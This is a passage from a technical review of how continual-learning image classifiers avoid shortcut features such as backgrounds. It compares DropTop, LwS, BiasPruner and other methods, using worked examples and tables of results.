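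The experiments give more direct support. In one, a network learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 2 from 3, with each digit in its own colour. It learned the second task more slowly and forgot the first faster than a network trained on ordinary digits.

Another experiment used ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. Kim and colleagues left out primates and split the other eight classes into four tasks, starting with dogs and birds. They trained one network on images showing only the backgrounds and another on images showing only the objects. After the first task, accuracy was 54.4% with backgrounds and 54.0% with objects. After the fourth, it was 16.3% with backgrounds and 21.2% with objects. When the networks learned all the classes together, the difference was only 0.7 points. Backgrounds became less useful than objects as the networks learned more tasks, although a network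 that sees only backgrounds differs from one that sees both and relies more on the background.

### Finding the positions to hide

At each step, the learner takes 32 images from the stream and 32 from the replay buffer. DropTop then

1. computes the feature maps of the first and last layers, and enlarges the last layer's map to the height and width of the first;
2. multiplies the two maps element by element and averages the result over the channels, which gives one value per position;
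3. sets the first layer's features to zero at the κ% of positions with the highest values;
4. runs the masked features through the rest of the network and updates the weights in the usual way.

In symbols, the map of values is

*A* = ChannelPool(*F*<sub>first</sub> ⊙ Upsample(*F*<sub>last</sub>))

where ⊙ is the element-by-element product. The last layer responds to features that help to identify a class but locates them only roughly, and the first layer adds finer detail. DropTop uses no mask at test time.

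For a small example, suppose each layer has one channel, the first layer's map has 10 by 10 positions, and the last layer's has 2 by 2. After enlargement, each last-layer value covers a quarter of the image. A photograph of a cow on grass might give these values:

| Quarter of the image | Last-layer value | First-layer values | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.1 | 0.2 at all 25 positions | 0.02 |
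| Cow's head | 0.6 | 0.9 at one position, 0.5 at 24 | 0.54 and 0.30 |
| Grass | 0.9 | 0.8 at four positions, 0.3 at 21 | 0.72 and 0.27 |
| Cow's body | 0.5 | 0.4 at all 25 positions | 0.20 |

With κ at 5%, DropTop hides five of the 100 positions, four on the grass and one on the cow's head. The other 21 grass positions remain visible.

Now suppose the network has learned to recognise cows by their heads, so the last-layer value is 0.9 for the head and 0.3 for the grass. The highest products are then 0.81 and 0.45, and all five hidden positions are on the head. DropTop is supposed to hide less in this case, so it adjusts κ during training.

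### Deciding how much to hide

DropTop keeps a separate κ for each class and repeatedly tries a slightly smaller and a slightly larger value, ακ and κ/α, where α is 0.9 by default. It switches between the two values every three updates and records how much the loss on that class's images in the replay buffer fell over those three updates. After 60 updates, it has ten measurements for each value and compares them with a *t*-test. If one value reduced the loss significantly more, κ moves in that direction. Otherwise, κ stays the same.

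The total share of hidden positions, γ, is always 5%, because a changing share could make training unstable. If κ is below 5%, DropTop chooses the rest of the hidden positions at random. For three of the five replay methods in the main experiments, κ also starts at 5%, so it can only fall at first because it cannot exceed γ.

For the cow class, DropTop first compares a κ of 4.5% with one of 5%, the limit, because the larger value would otherwise be 5.56%. Suppose the loss falls by 0.06 on average with the smaller value and by 0.02 with the larger, and both sets of measurements have a standard deviation of 0.03. The test then gives *t* = 2.98 and a *p*-value of about 0.004, so κ falls to 4.5%. If the standard deviation were 0.08, the *p*-value would be about 0.14 and κ would not change. A second decrease would bring κ to 4.05%, and in the example DropTop would then hide the four strongest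 positions and one chosen at random from the other 96.

A single pass leaves little time for these adjustments. The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 provide about 1,560 updates, enough for 26 tests. A class that arrives in the last of five tasks gets only about five tests, so its κ could fall no lower than 2.95%. Some adjustments will also be accidental, since the test has a 5% chance of error in each direction.

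Alternating between two values in one network could also distort the comparison, because the effects of one value carry over into the measurements of the other. Kim and colleagues checked this by giving each value its own network, which would be impractical for a streaming learner. The two versions matched on 82.1% of adjustments, and accuracy was 61.0% with one network and 61.5% with two.

DropTop takes much less memory and time than training a second network. Adding it to a simple replay method increased memory use by 1.2% and running time by about 16%, from 42.6 to 49.3 minutes. The paper's figure of 13.6% for running time apparently comes from dividing the increase by the longer time.

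### Results with and without the shortcut

Kim and colleagues added DropTop to five replay methods that differ mainly in how they choose or use stored images. ER replays a random selection, and DER++ also trains the network to preserve its earlier outputs. MIR replays the images whose loss would increase most after the next update. GSS selects images with varied gradients, and ASER selects images that help preserve the boundaries between classes.

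For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-9, the test images contained the same shortcuts as the training images. Two other versions of the ImageNet-9 test set each removed a likely shortcut, one by deleting the backgrounds and the other by changing the textures. The table shows accuracy without and with DropTop, measured at the end of each task and then averaged.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-9 | No background | Changed textures |
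|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 25.3% → 26.5% | 55.4% → 61.0% | 46.1% → 48.9% | 32.8% → 35.9% | 39.3% → 41.3% |
| DER++ | 23.6% → 25.1% | 59.8% → 62.6% | 44.2% → 45.4% | 33.2% → 34.5% | 37.8% → 39.7% |
| MIR | 20.8% → 22.4% | 51.5% → 51.6% | 39.3% → 42.0% | 32.1% → 35.4% | 34.0% → 36.1% |
| GSS | 21.8% → 23.7% | 46.0% → 49.1% | 40.3% → 41.3% | 34.5% → 36.5% | 35.3% → 35.9% |
| ASER | 32.7% → 33.4% | 50.3% → 51.3% | 39.7% → 41.6% | 30.2% → 31.2% | 33.6% → 35.5% |

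Accuracy rose in all 25 comparisons, by 1.9 points on average. The paper's headline figure of "up to 10.4%" is a relative improvement. It comes from MIR on images without backgrounds, where accuracy rose by 3.3 points, from 32.1% to 35.4%. The largest gain in points was 5.6, for ER on CIFAR-10.

Forgetting fell in 23 of the comparisons. It rose from 45.0 to 47.8 points for ER on images without backgrounds, and from 27.9 to 28.4 for GSS on CIFAR-100. These increases may be due to chance, since the forgetting results were noisy, with a standard error of 3.7 points for the 47.8 figure. Some of the decreases may also be due to chance, such as DER++'s fall from 63.0 to 60.7 on ImageNet-9, where the standard errors were about five points.

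Most of DropTop's improvement looks like a general gain in accuracy, not a reduction in the use of shortcuts. If DropTop mainly reduced reliance on backgrounds, it should help more on images without them. Kim and colleagues say that it does, and the relative gains on these images are larger, but the gains in percentage points are almost the same. Averaged over the five methods, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 43.8% on ordinary ImageNet-9 images and from 32.6% to 34.7% on images without backgrounds, so the gap narrowed only from 9.4 to 9.1 points. For images with changed textures, the gap widened slightly, from 5.9 to 6.1 points.

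Kim and colleagues also tested DropTop with L2P and DualPrompt, which learn prompts for a pretrained transformer. They gave both methods a small replay buffer. These networks started with much higher accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet-9 | No background | Changed textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P, accuracy | 95.3% → 97.1% | 91.0% → 92.9% | 87.7% → 89.7% |
| L2P, forgetting | 12.6 → 5.6 | 20.6 → 12.7 | 25.8 → 18.3 |
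| DualPrompt, accuracy | 96.1% → 97.5% | 90.8% → 93.5% | 86.3% → 89.9% |
| DualPrompt, forgetting | 9.9 → 3.7 | 20.0 → 9.8 | 29.2 → 16.6 |

The paper's other headline figure, a reduction in forgetting of "up to 63.2%", comes from DualPrompt, whose forgetting fell from 9.9 to 3.7 points. DualPrompt also provides the best evidence of reduced bias. With DropTop, removing the background lowered its accuracy by 4.0 points instead of 5.3, and changing textures lowered it by 7.6 points instead of 9.8. L2P's accuracy drops hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, DropTop slightly lowered DualPrompt's average accuracy, from 83.2% to 82.7%.

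### Which parts of DropTop help?

Kim and colleagues compared DropTop with three simpler versions. The first row of this table averages the undebiased results of the five replay methods above and is not part of their comparison. The biased sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ordinary ImageNet-9, and the unbiased sets are the two altered versions of ImageNet-9.

| Version | Biased sets | Unbiased sets |
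|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| Random positions | 39.9% | 33.6% |
| Strongest positions, using the last layer only | 39.8% | 33.7% |
| Strongest positions, fixed share | 40.9% | 35.8% |
| Full DropTop | 41.7% | 36.4% |

Hiding random positions made almost no difference on the biased sets and lowered accuracy on the unbiased ones, so the benefit does not come from dropping features in general. Hiding the strongest positions instead added 1.0 point over random dropping on the biased sets and 2.2 points on the unbiased sets. Adjusting κ added another 0.8 and 0.6 points, respectively, but MIR did better with a fixed κ on both kinds of test set, as did DER++ on the unbiased sets.

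When the mask did not use the first layer, the whole benefit disappeared, so a strong response in the last layer is not enough to find positions worth hiding. The first layers of image networks mostly detect edges, colours and simple textures, so DropTop may work by hiding sharp local detail in regions that matter for classification. Kim and colleagues did not test a mask based on the first layer alone, which would show how much the last layer contributes.

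The results for GSS and ASER are harder to explain. There, κ starts at only 0.5%, so DropTop initially picks nine out of ten hidden positions at random. Reaching 5% would take 22 increases, and on CIFAR-100 even classes in the first task get only 26 tests, so most of their hidden positions must have been random for much of the training. Yet with GSS, the full method beat random dropping by 3.2 points on the biased sets. Activation strength can account for this only if very few well-chosen positions matter a great deal.

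Giving each class its own κ also seems important. When ER used a single κ for all classes on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 5.6% lower in relative terms, which is more than half of DropTop's gain over ER on that dataset. Weakening the strongest positions instead of removing them lowered accuracy by 1.1%.

### Does strong activation indicate a shortcut?

Choe and Shim (2019), in *Attention-based Dropout Layer for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, use almost the same mask but make the opposite assumption about what it hides. They average a feature map over its channels and hide the strongest positions, which they treat as the most distinctive part of the object, such as a person's face. Hiding the face makes the network learn the rest of the body, which helps it locate the whole person. They warn that a network that never sees the most distinctive part during training becomes much less accurate,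 so they apply the mask only some of the time. DropTop applies its mask at every step, although it hides only 5% of positions.

Multiplying early and late feature maps also has a precedent. Kim and colleagues cite *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2021) on the value of low-level detail. That method multiplies the maps to find the object, treating high values as the object and low values as the background.

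*Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a third interpretation. It uses class activation maps, which show how much each position contributes to a class's score. Maps for classes with few training images differed more from those of a network trained on plenty of images of every class. Wan and colleagues take scattered or widely spread evidence as a sign of a shortcut, and compact evidence as a sign of the object. If they are right, hiding the strongest 5% of positions would often hide the object and leave most of a background shortcut visible. Their rule has exceptions too, such as a watermark, which is a compact shortcut.

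The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that easy features are prominent in a network's representations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks trained to compute one easy and one difficult feature. The easy feature accounted for more of the variation in their representations, even when the network had fully learned the difficult one first, though this order narrowed the gap. So both simplicity and learning order affect how prominent a feature is. But a core feature can also be simple. Stripes are an easy way to recognise a zebra, and a method that hides prominent features would hide them as readily as it hides grass.

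Hiding strong evidence can still reduce bias, at least offline. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) first trains a network fully, then uses its gradients to find the regions that contribute most to each prediction, hides them, and trains for one more pass. Compared with standard training, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 78.0% on CelebA and from 80.8% to 86.4% on a corrected version of Waterbirds. MaskTune used no group labels, even for choosing settings.

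MaskTune also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-9 images from 96.3% to 95.6% and raised it from 85.6% to 88.1% on images without backgrounds, as one would expect if the network relied less on backgrounds. The gap narrowed by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for DropTop on the replay methods. MaskTune has the advantage of starting with a fully trained network, so the features the network relies on are already clear. However, it hides whatever features that network found first, "whether they are spurious or not", and more than one extra pass made the network forget useful features.

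Activation may not be the best basis for choosing which features to hide. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, introduced representation self-challenging (RSC), an offline method that hides the features with the largest gradients, which are those to which the correct class's score is most sensitive. They trained networks on three styles of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested them on a fourth. Average accuracy was 79.9% with standard training, 81.2% when they hid random features, 82.9% when they hid the most active ones and 85.2% with RSC. A streaming learner could use gradients too, but computing them would add part of a backward pass to each update.

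### Does a lower loss indicate less bias?

DropTop raises κ if hiding more positions makes the training loss fall faster. Kim and colleagues reason that a better κ improves training performance, so a larger fall in the loss means DropTop has removed more of the shortcut.

If the shortcut works throughout the training data, the test is more likely to favour a lower κ. Suppose 95% of the cows in the replay buffer stand on grass. The network will reduce its loss on these cows more easily when less of the grass is hidden, so DropTop would tend to hide the fewest grass positions when hiding them matters most. Huang and colleagues describe the same conflict in RSC, where hiding less gives a lower training error but hiding more narrows the difference between training and test error.

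The rule makes more sense for local spurious features. A dog's legs, for example, stop being useful when the buffer also contains reptiles and other four-legged animals. Hiding the legs could reduce the loss on dogs, because the network has to choose among all the classes seen so far. DropTop may therefore work better against such features than against a bias present throughout the stream.

The published results do not include worst-group accuracy, so they cannot confirm this. Testing on images without a background shows whether the network can classify the object without that shortcut, but not what happens when the background is typical of another class, as with a cow on sand. The version of ImageNet-9 that places each object on a random background, which Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used, would have been a closer test.

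### Shortcuts that a mask cannot isolate

DropTop removes every channel at a hidden position, so it can separate a shortcut from the core feature only if they are in different places. Grass next to a cow meets this condition, but the coloured digits that Kim and colleagues used to demonstrate the problem do not, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Hiding part of a red zero removes some of its shape and leaves the rest red. Kim and colleagues did not report testing DropTop on these digits.

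A shortcut can also cover the whole image. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues note that MaskTune may fail when a camera or medical scanner slightly changes all the pixel values, and DropTop has the same limitation. A method could instead hide whole channels, some of which may respond mainly to colour or texture. When Huang and colleagues added channel hiding to RSC, average accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.2%.

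### Tests by other researchers

RSC's later results are a reason to be cautious about a method's first results. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that compares methods for handling unfamiliar types of data under the same conditions. None of the methods it tested beat standard training by a significant margin. In the DomainBed results reported in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), RSC averaged 70.6% over six datasets, compared with 70.9% for standard training. On the set of image styles where RSC had originally gained more than five points, it scored 85.2% and standard training scored 85.5%.

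All the DropTop results above come from its own paper. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) tests continual learners on data where the shortcuts are skin tone and added noise. It compares against the debiasing methods BiasPruner and BGS, but not DropTop.

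## Which other continual-learning methods work without bias labels?

Several other continual-learning methods train without bias labels, but they make many passes over each task, and most require known task boundaries. One of them, Learning without Shortcuts (LwS), also addresses bias in the replay buffer, which DropTop does not.

### How the replay buffer becomes biased

Many replay methods fill their buffer by reservoir sampling, which gives every past image the same chance of being stored, so the buffer has about the same share of bias-conflicting images as the stream. Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* that such a buffer can strengthen the shortcut, because it holds the only images the learner still has from earlier tasks.

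Their experiments used eight tasks and a buffer of 1,024 images, which leaves 128 images per task at the end. If 95% of images are bias-aligned, a random sample of 128 contains only about six bias-conflicting images, or three per class. A buffer of 256 leaves 32 images per task, with a 19% chance that none is bias-conflicting.

Adding an offline debiasing method to a random buffer helped little. On one sequence of tasks, BPA, which gives more weight to small clusters with high losses, reached a worst-group accuracy of 15.1% without a buffer and 16.0% with one.

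### Filling the buffer by loss

LwS, the method that Capitani and colleagues propose, chooses stored images by their loss. For each task, it

1. divides the images of each class into clusters with *k*-means, using features from a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet;
2. trains the main network to predict both the label and the cluster, and weights each image's label loss according to its cluster;
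3. records the loss of every image after five passes, then fills the task's share of the buffer evenly across ranges of loss;
4. mixes the stored images into later training, and keeps the network's cluster predictions for them close to the earlier ones.

The weight of an image in cluster *c* is

*w*<sub>c</sub> = (*L*<sub>label</sub> + γ*L*<sub>cluster</sub>) / *N*<sub>c</sub>

where *N*<sub>c</sub> is the size of the cluster, and the two losses are averages over its members. Without the second loss, this is BPA's weight. Capitani and colleagues add it because a cluster that the network finds hard to predict may mix different groups, such as blond men and blond women. Raising γ from 0 to 1 raised worst-group accuracy from 47.6% to 58.3%.

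The buffer rule divides *M* places among the *t* tasks seen so far, and each task's share among *n* loss ranges of equal width. Each range therefore gets *M*/(*tn*) places. With 1,024 places, the fourth task gets 256, and each of four ranges gets 64. Suppose the task has 4,480 images, of which 224 are bias-conflicting, with losses between 0 and 4:

| Loss | Images | Bias-conflicting images | Places | Expected bias-conflicting images stored |
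|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4,200 | 20 | 64 | 0.3 |
| 1 to 2 | 120 | 60 | 64 | 32 |
| 2 to 3 | 90 | 80 | 64 | 57 |
| 3 to 4 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 59 |
| Total | 4,480 | 224 | 256 | 148 |

A random sample of 256 images would contain about 13 bias-conflicting ones.

The rule is sensitive to outliers because the smallest and largest losses set the ranges. If one more image had a loss of 16, each range would be four units wide and all the other images would fall into the first. The rule would then store the outlier and 64 of the other images, about three of them bias-conflicting. Mislabelled images would also take up places in the high-loss ranges.

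Capitani and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the loss separates the two kinds of image. The AUC is the probability that a random bias-conflicting image has a higher loss than a random bias-aligned one, so 0.5 means that the loss separates them no better than chance. They wait five passes because the difference in loss appears early in training. The AUC fell gradually after LwS had filled the buffer, as one would expect if the network was learning to classify the bias-conflicting images.

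They also varied the share of bias-aligned images between 70% and 90%. A weaker correlation makes the network less likely to rely on the shortcut, so the loss should be a poorer guide, but the shortcut should also do less harm. LwS's accuracy stayed fairly steady over this range. The replay method DER++ and training on all the tasks together both did worse as the correlation grew stronger.

### How good are the results?

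Capitani and colleagues made two sequences of eight tasks from CelebA. Each task is a different yes-or-no question, such as whether a person is wearing a necklace, and gender is always the shortcut. A third sequence, B-Camelyon, has four tasks, each to detect whether a medical image shows a tumour, with the hospital as the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, both averaged over the tasks at the end of training.

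| Method | Group labels | B-CelebA1 | B-CelebA2 | B-Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | 14.9% / 60.1% | 8.1% / 56.1% | 48.5% / 85.8% |
| DER++ | No | 21.8% / 61.3% | 18.0% / 60.9% | 53.4% / 82.6% |
| LwS | No | 58.8% / 71.4% | 50.9% / 70.7% | 80.4% / 92.5% |
| BGS | Yes | 55.7% / 74.6% | 56.6% / 76.5% | 77.6% / 91.9% |

Random guessing would average 50% accuracy in every group. DER++ scored far below that on faces because its predictions systematically followed gender. LwS's 58.8% is about nine points above guessing, and its 50.9% on the second sequence is about the same as guessing. This comparison slightly understates LwS's advantage, because the measure takes the lowest-scoring of four groups with about 100 test images each, and random guessing would average about 45% on its lowest-scoring group.

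LwS reduced the bias considerably. On B-CelebA1, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 39.6 points with DER++ and 12.6 with LwS. LwS also came close to BGS, which balances its buffer with group labels. The three-point difference between them on B-CelebA1 is weak evidence that either is better, because the standard deviations over three runs were 2.4 and 2.9 points.

Most of the gain comes from how LwS fills its buffer. In a separate comparison, Capitani and colleagues changed only the filling method. The figures are worst-group accuracies, first with random filling and then with loss-based filling.

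| Buffer size | B-CelebA1 | B-CelebA2 | B-Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 14.1% → 36.3% | 18.7% → 51.6% | 41.4% → 79.4% |
| 512 | 18.5% → 52.1% | 19.4% → 48.5% | 36.8% → 79.6% |
| 1,024 | 17.9% → 57.0% | 20.5% → 53.4% | 55.8% → 80.4% |

On all three sequences, LwS was more accurate with a buffer of 256 images chosen by loss than with 1,024 chosen at random. With the random buffer of 1,024 images, LwS was less accurate than DER++ on B-CelebA1, even though it still used its clusters and weights. The cluster weights made a much smaller difference than how the buffer images were chosen. Fixing the weights at 1 lowered accuracy on B-CelebA1 from 58.8% to 52.8%.

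The accuracy of LwS also depended on the number of loss ranges and the networks' starting weights, both of which are hard to choose without group labels. Accuracy on B-CelebA1 was 61.6% with four loss ranges but 50.4% with 32. With starting weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of photographs, LwS scored 54.4% on B-CelebA1 and only 36.0% on B-CelebA2, still well above DER++ at 15.3% and 10.5%.

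LwS relaxes the streaming conditions. It makes 25 passes over each task, needs all of the task's images at once to form the clusters, and can't store an image until the fifth pass. It also requires knowing where each task begins. A streaming version could update the clusters as images arrived and compare each new loss with recent ones. But it would have to store or discard each image when it first arrived, and the network may not yet have learned the shortcut by then.

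### Pruning the units that respond to easy images

Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024), in *BiasPruner*, store no past images at all. Their method gives each task its own subnetwork, a subset of the units in one fixed network, and tries to leave out the units that carry the shortcut. For each task, it

1. trains the network for up to 200 passes with generalised cross-entropy, the loss that LfF uses to make a network biased;
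2. collects the easy images of each class, which the network gets right with a probability of at least 0.7, and the hard ones, which it gets wrong;
3. scores every unit and removes the 60% with the highest scores;
4. fine-tunes the remaining units for 20 passes, with more weight on hard images, and freezes them.

If *a*<sub>n</sub> is the map of unit *n*'s responses across an image, the unit's score for a class is

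*S*<sub>n</sub> = (average of Var(*a*<sub>n</sub>) over easy images) − (average of Var(*a*<sub>n</sub>) over hard images)

Suppose a unit that detects grass has an average variance of 0.8 on easy images and 0.2 on hard ones, while a unit that detects the cow's outline has 0.5 on both. Their scores are 0.6 and 0, so the method removes the grass unit first.

Later tasks can use the removed units and can also reuse frozen units without changing them. Freezing prevents forgetting and backward bias transfer within each subnetwork, but capacity is limited. If every task picked its 40% of the units regardless of earlier use, under 5% would still be free after six tasks.

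The main test used photographs of 114 skin conditions, split into six tasks, with skin tone as the shortcut. Two methods in this table used skin-tone labels during training. FairDisCo also learned each task separately, so forgetting did not affect it.

| Method | Bias labels in training | Overall accuracy | Lowest accuracy on any skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | 22.1% | 18.7% |
| EWC | No | 32.4% | 24.4% |
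| PackNet (one subnetwork per task) | No | 41.4% | 31.9% |
| BiasPruner | No | 51.2% | 43.5% |
| PackNet with resampling | Yes | 50.1% | 43.4% |
| FairDisCo | Yes | 54.8% | 46.8% |

BiasPruner matched a method that used skin-tone labels to rebalance the data. It also beat PackNet by five points on a second set of skin images, where the shortcut was age, and by about five points on chest X-rays, where the shortcut was gender.

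The pruning itself contributed little to this. In the journal version of *BiasPruner*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of the method one at a time. Removing random units instead of the highest-scoring ones lowered overall accuracy on the skin-tone data only from 51.2% to 50.8% and barely changed the reported fairness measure. Fine-tuning without the extra weight on hard images lowered accuracy to 48.1%, the largest drop of any change.

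That weight is exp(α·GCE), where α is between 0 and 1 and GCE is the image's loss in the biased network. Since this loss cannot exceed 1/0.7, no image's weight is more than about 4.2 times another's. Much of BiasPruner's success therefore comes from mild reweighting based on a biased network's mistakes, the same signal that LfF uses.

A separate test supports the claim that this reduces bias. Bayasi and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a new classifier to predict skin tone, age or gender from the networks' features. The classifier scored 0.63 to 0.83 on versions trained without the weighting and 0.49 to 0.67 on the full method, where 0.5 is chance.

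BiasPruner's results would be somewhat harder to achieve in practice than the evaluation suggests, for two reasons. First, the method adds up each subnetwork's highest outputs over a test batch and uses the subnetwork with the largest total to classify every image in the batch, which only makes sense if all the images come from the same task. Second, Bayasi and colleagues chose the final weights partly by using a fairness measure that requires bias labels for the validation data.

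A newer method, C<sup>3</sup>L, steers a network's explanations towards meaningful parts of the image. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* reports that it is more accurate than BiasPruner and BGS on both of the paper's biased datasets. The comparison uses overall accuracy, not worst-group accuracy.

### Forgetting on purpose

If a network has learned a shortcut, forgetting it should help. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) call this benign forgetting in *Learning without Prejudices*, and they call the loss of useful knowledge malignant forgetting. Their method discourages malignant forgetting by generating representations of past data for the classifier to keep training on. It encourages benign forgetting by altering images' features and using contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related examples similar representations.

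Jeon and colleagues report that this works on biased sequences of tasks, but it did poorly in the comparison by Capitani and colleagues. Its worst-group accuracy was 19.4% on B-CelebA1 and 13.4% on B-CelebA2, no better than DER++. Capitani and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a generative network as the data changes. They were comparing it with their own method, so a neutral comparison would be stronger evidence.

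In *ErrorEraser*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025) also try to make networks forget on purpose, but by "data bias" they mean wrong labels. Their method learns how common each combination of features and label is, then treats examples with the rarest combinations as probable errors. It fine-tunes the network to put these examples in an extra class, then deletes that class, which is meant to remove what the network learned from them.

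In the main test, the researchers mislabeled half the images in certain CIFAR-10 classes as a similar class, such as trucks as cars. Adding ErrorEraser to EWC reduced forgetting from 12.1 to 3.4 points. It also raised both of the paper's accuracy measures, which cover new and past tasks, from 65.1% and 69.5% to 78.3%. EWC alone scored lower than this even with correct labels, so ErrorEraser must do more than undo the labeling errors.

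On WebVision, a set of web images with real labelling errors, the gains were much smaller, at 1.4 and 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10 with only 10% of labels wrong, ErrorEraser made DER++ less accurate on both measures.

ErrorEraser could be harmful when the bias is a shortcut such as grass. A correctly labelled cow on sand is an uncommon combination of features and label, so ErrorEraser might identify it as an error and make the network forget it. LwS would try to store the same image. Cao and colleagues did not test this case.

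### Short-sighted features and slow methods

*Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that see each example once. Myopia is its term for the tendency to learn simple features that suit the current task but not the full set of classes, like the dog's legs in Kim and colleagues' example. Its proposed remedy, NsCE, combines a term that pushes classes apart with targeted replay and a pretrained model, so that the network quickly learns features that distinguish all the classes. This could help with local spurious features, but it doesn't obviously discourage a shortcut that keeps predicting the label throughout the stream.

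*Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* also stresses throughput, the number of examples a model can process in a given time, which limits how much of a fast stream it can use. Suppose a learner can just keep up with a stream when it uses each image once. It would have time for only 4% of the images if it made 25 passes, as LwS does, and less than 0.5% if it made 220, BiasPruner's maximum.

### What each method requires

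The entries for Learning without Prejudices describe how Capitani and colleagues ran it.

| Method | Passes over each task | Pretrained model | Task boundaries | What it keeps from the past | Assumption about the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DropTop | 1 | Optional | Not used by the mask | Replay buffer | The shortcut produces the strongest activations |
| LwS | 25, with losses recorded after 5 | Needed for clustering | Needed | Replay buffer, up to 1,024 images in the tests | Bias-conflicting images have higher losses |
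| BiasPruner | Up to 200, then 20 | Not required | Needed | One frozen subnetwork per task, no images | The shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature |
| Learning without Prejudices | 25 | ImageNet weights | Given | Generated representations | A network can forget shortcuts and keep useful features |
| ErrorEraser | 100, then fine-tuning | Not required | Needed, also at test time | A model of past features, no images | The bias consists of wrong labels on unusual examples |

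## Can a method be tuned and judged without group labels?

Every debiasing method has settings to choose, such as how long to train a biased network or how much extra weight to give its mistakes. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one that does best on a validation set. Many methods that train without group labels still need them for this step. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) lists JTT, LfF, CVaR DRO and EIIL among these methods, and GEORGE, MaskTune and DebiAN among those that need no group labels at all.

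Some researchers even tune on the test set. The method in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.97% when tuned on test data and 88.63% when tuned on held-out validation data. Part of that difference may be because the second version trained on only two thirds as many images.

### Why average accuracy favours the biased network

Without group labels, the obvious way to choose is by average validation accuracy. Suppose the validation set has 1,000 cows and camels in the same proportions as the training set, and two settings produce these networks, each equally accurate on both animals:

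| | 950 bias-aligned images | 50 bias-conflicting images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 931 right (98%) | 15 right (30%) | 94.6% | 30% |
| Network B | 893 right (94%) | 40 right (80%) | 93.3% | 80% |

Network A relies more on the background than network B but has higher average accuracy. It classifies 38 more bias-aligned images correctly and 25 fewer bias-conflicting ones. Choosing by average accuracy would favor network B if more than about 7.4% of the validation images were bias-conflicting.

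Using average validation accuracy to decide when to stop can also end training too soon. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds, its accuracy on bias-aligned images fell for a period while its accuracy on bias-conflicting images kept rising. Average accuracy fell too, so a rule that stops training when validation accuracy drops would have kept the more biased network.

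Yang and colleagues found a simple alternative that needs only class labels, which is to stop training when accuracy on the worst class is highest. On six datasets, this gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points below when stopping by average accuracy. On the chest X-rays in CheXpert, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points.

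Worst-class accuracy would not help with the cows and camels, though. Both classes have the same mix of backgrounds, so each network's worst-class accuracy equals its average accuracy, and network A again scores higher. The measure works best when the worst group makes up much of a rare class. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs with a spurious correlation but little class imbalance, tuning by worst-class accuracy lost 1.5 points and tuning by average accuracy lost 1.9, so the choice between them made almost no difference.

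### An evaluation with several biases at once

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods using the same network and the same tuning procedure on each dataset. Five of the methods use bias labels in training:

- upweighting, which gives small groups more weight
- Group DRO
- RUBi, which gives more weight to examples that the bias label alone doesn't predict
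- LNL, which trains features from which a second network cannot predict the bias
- IRM

The other two are LfF and spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs so that one dominant feature doesn't keep the network from learning others.

The three datasets were CelebA, Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD. The researchers built Biased MNIST, in which a handwritten digit appears in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven other properties, including the background colour, the texture and the shapes in the other cells, each match the digit in 70% of training images. GQA-OOD consists of questions about photographs. The table shows accuracy averaged equally over groups or, for GQA-OOD, over common and rare answers.

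| Method | Bias labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Upweighting | Yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| LNL | Yes | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| IRM | Yes | 79.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| LfF | No | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

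On Biased MNIST, the methods that use bias labels were given labels for one property at a time. Upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi relied less on that property but still used the other six. When all seven were labelled, these methods did worse than standard training, probably because seven properties with ten values each make ten million groups, most of them empty. On GQA-OOD, Group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups but 10.8% with 115.

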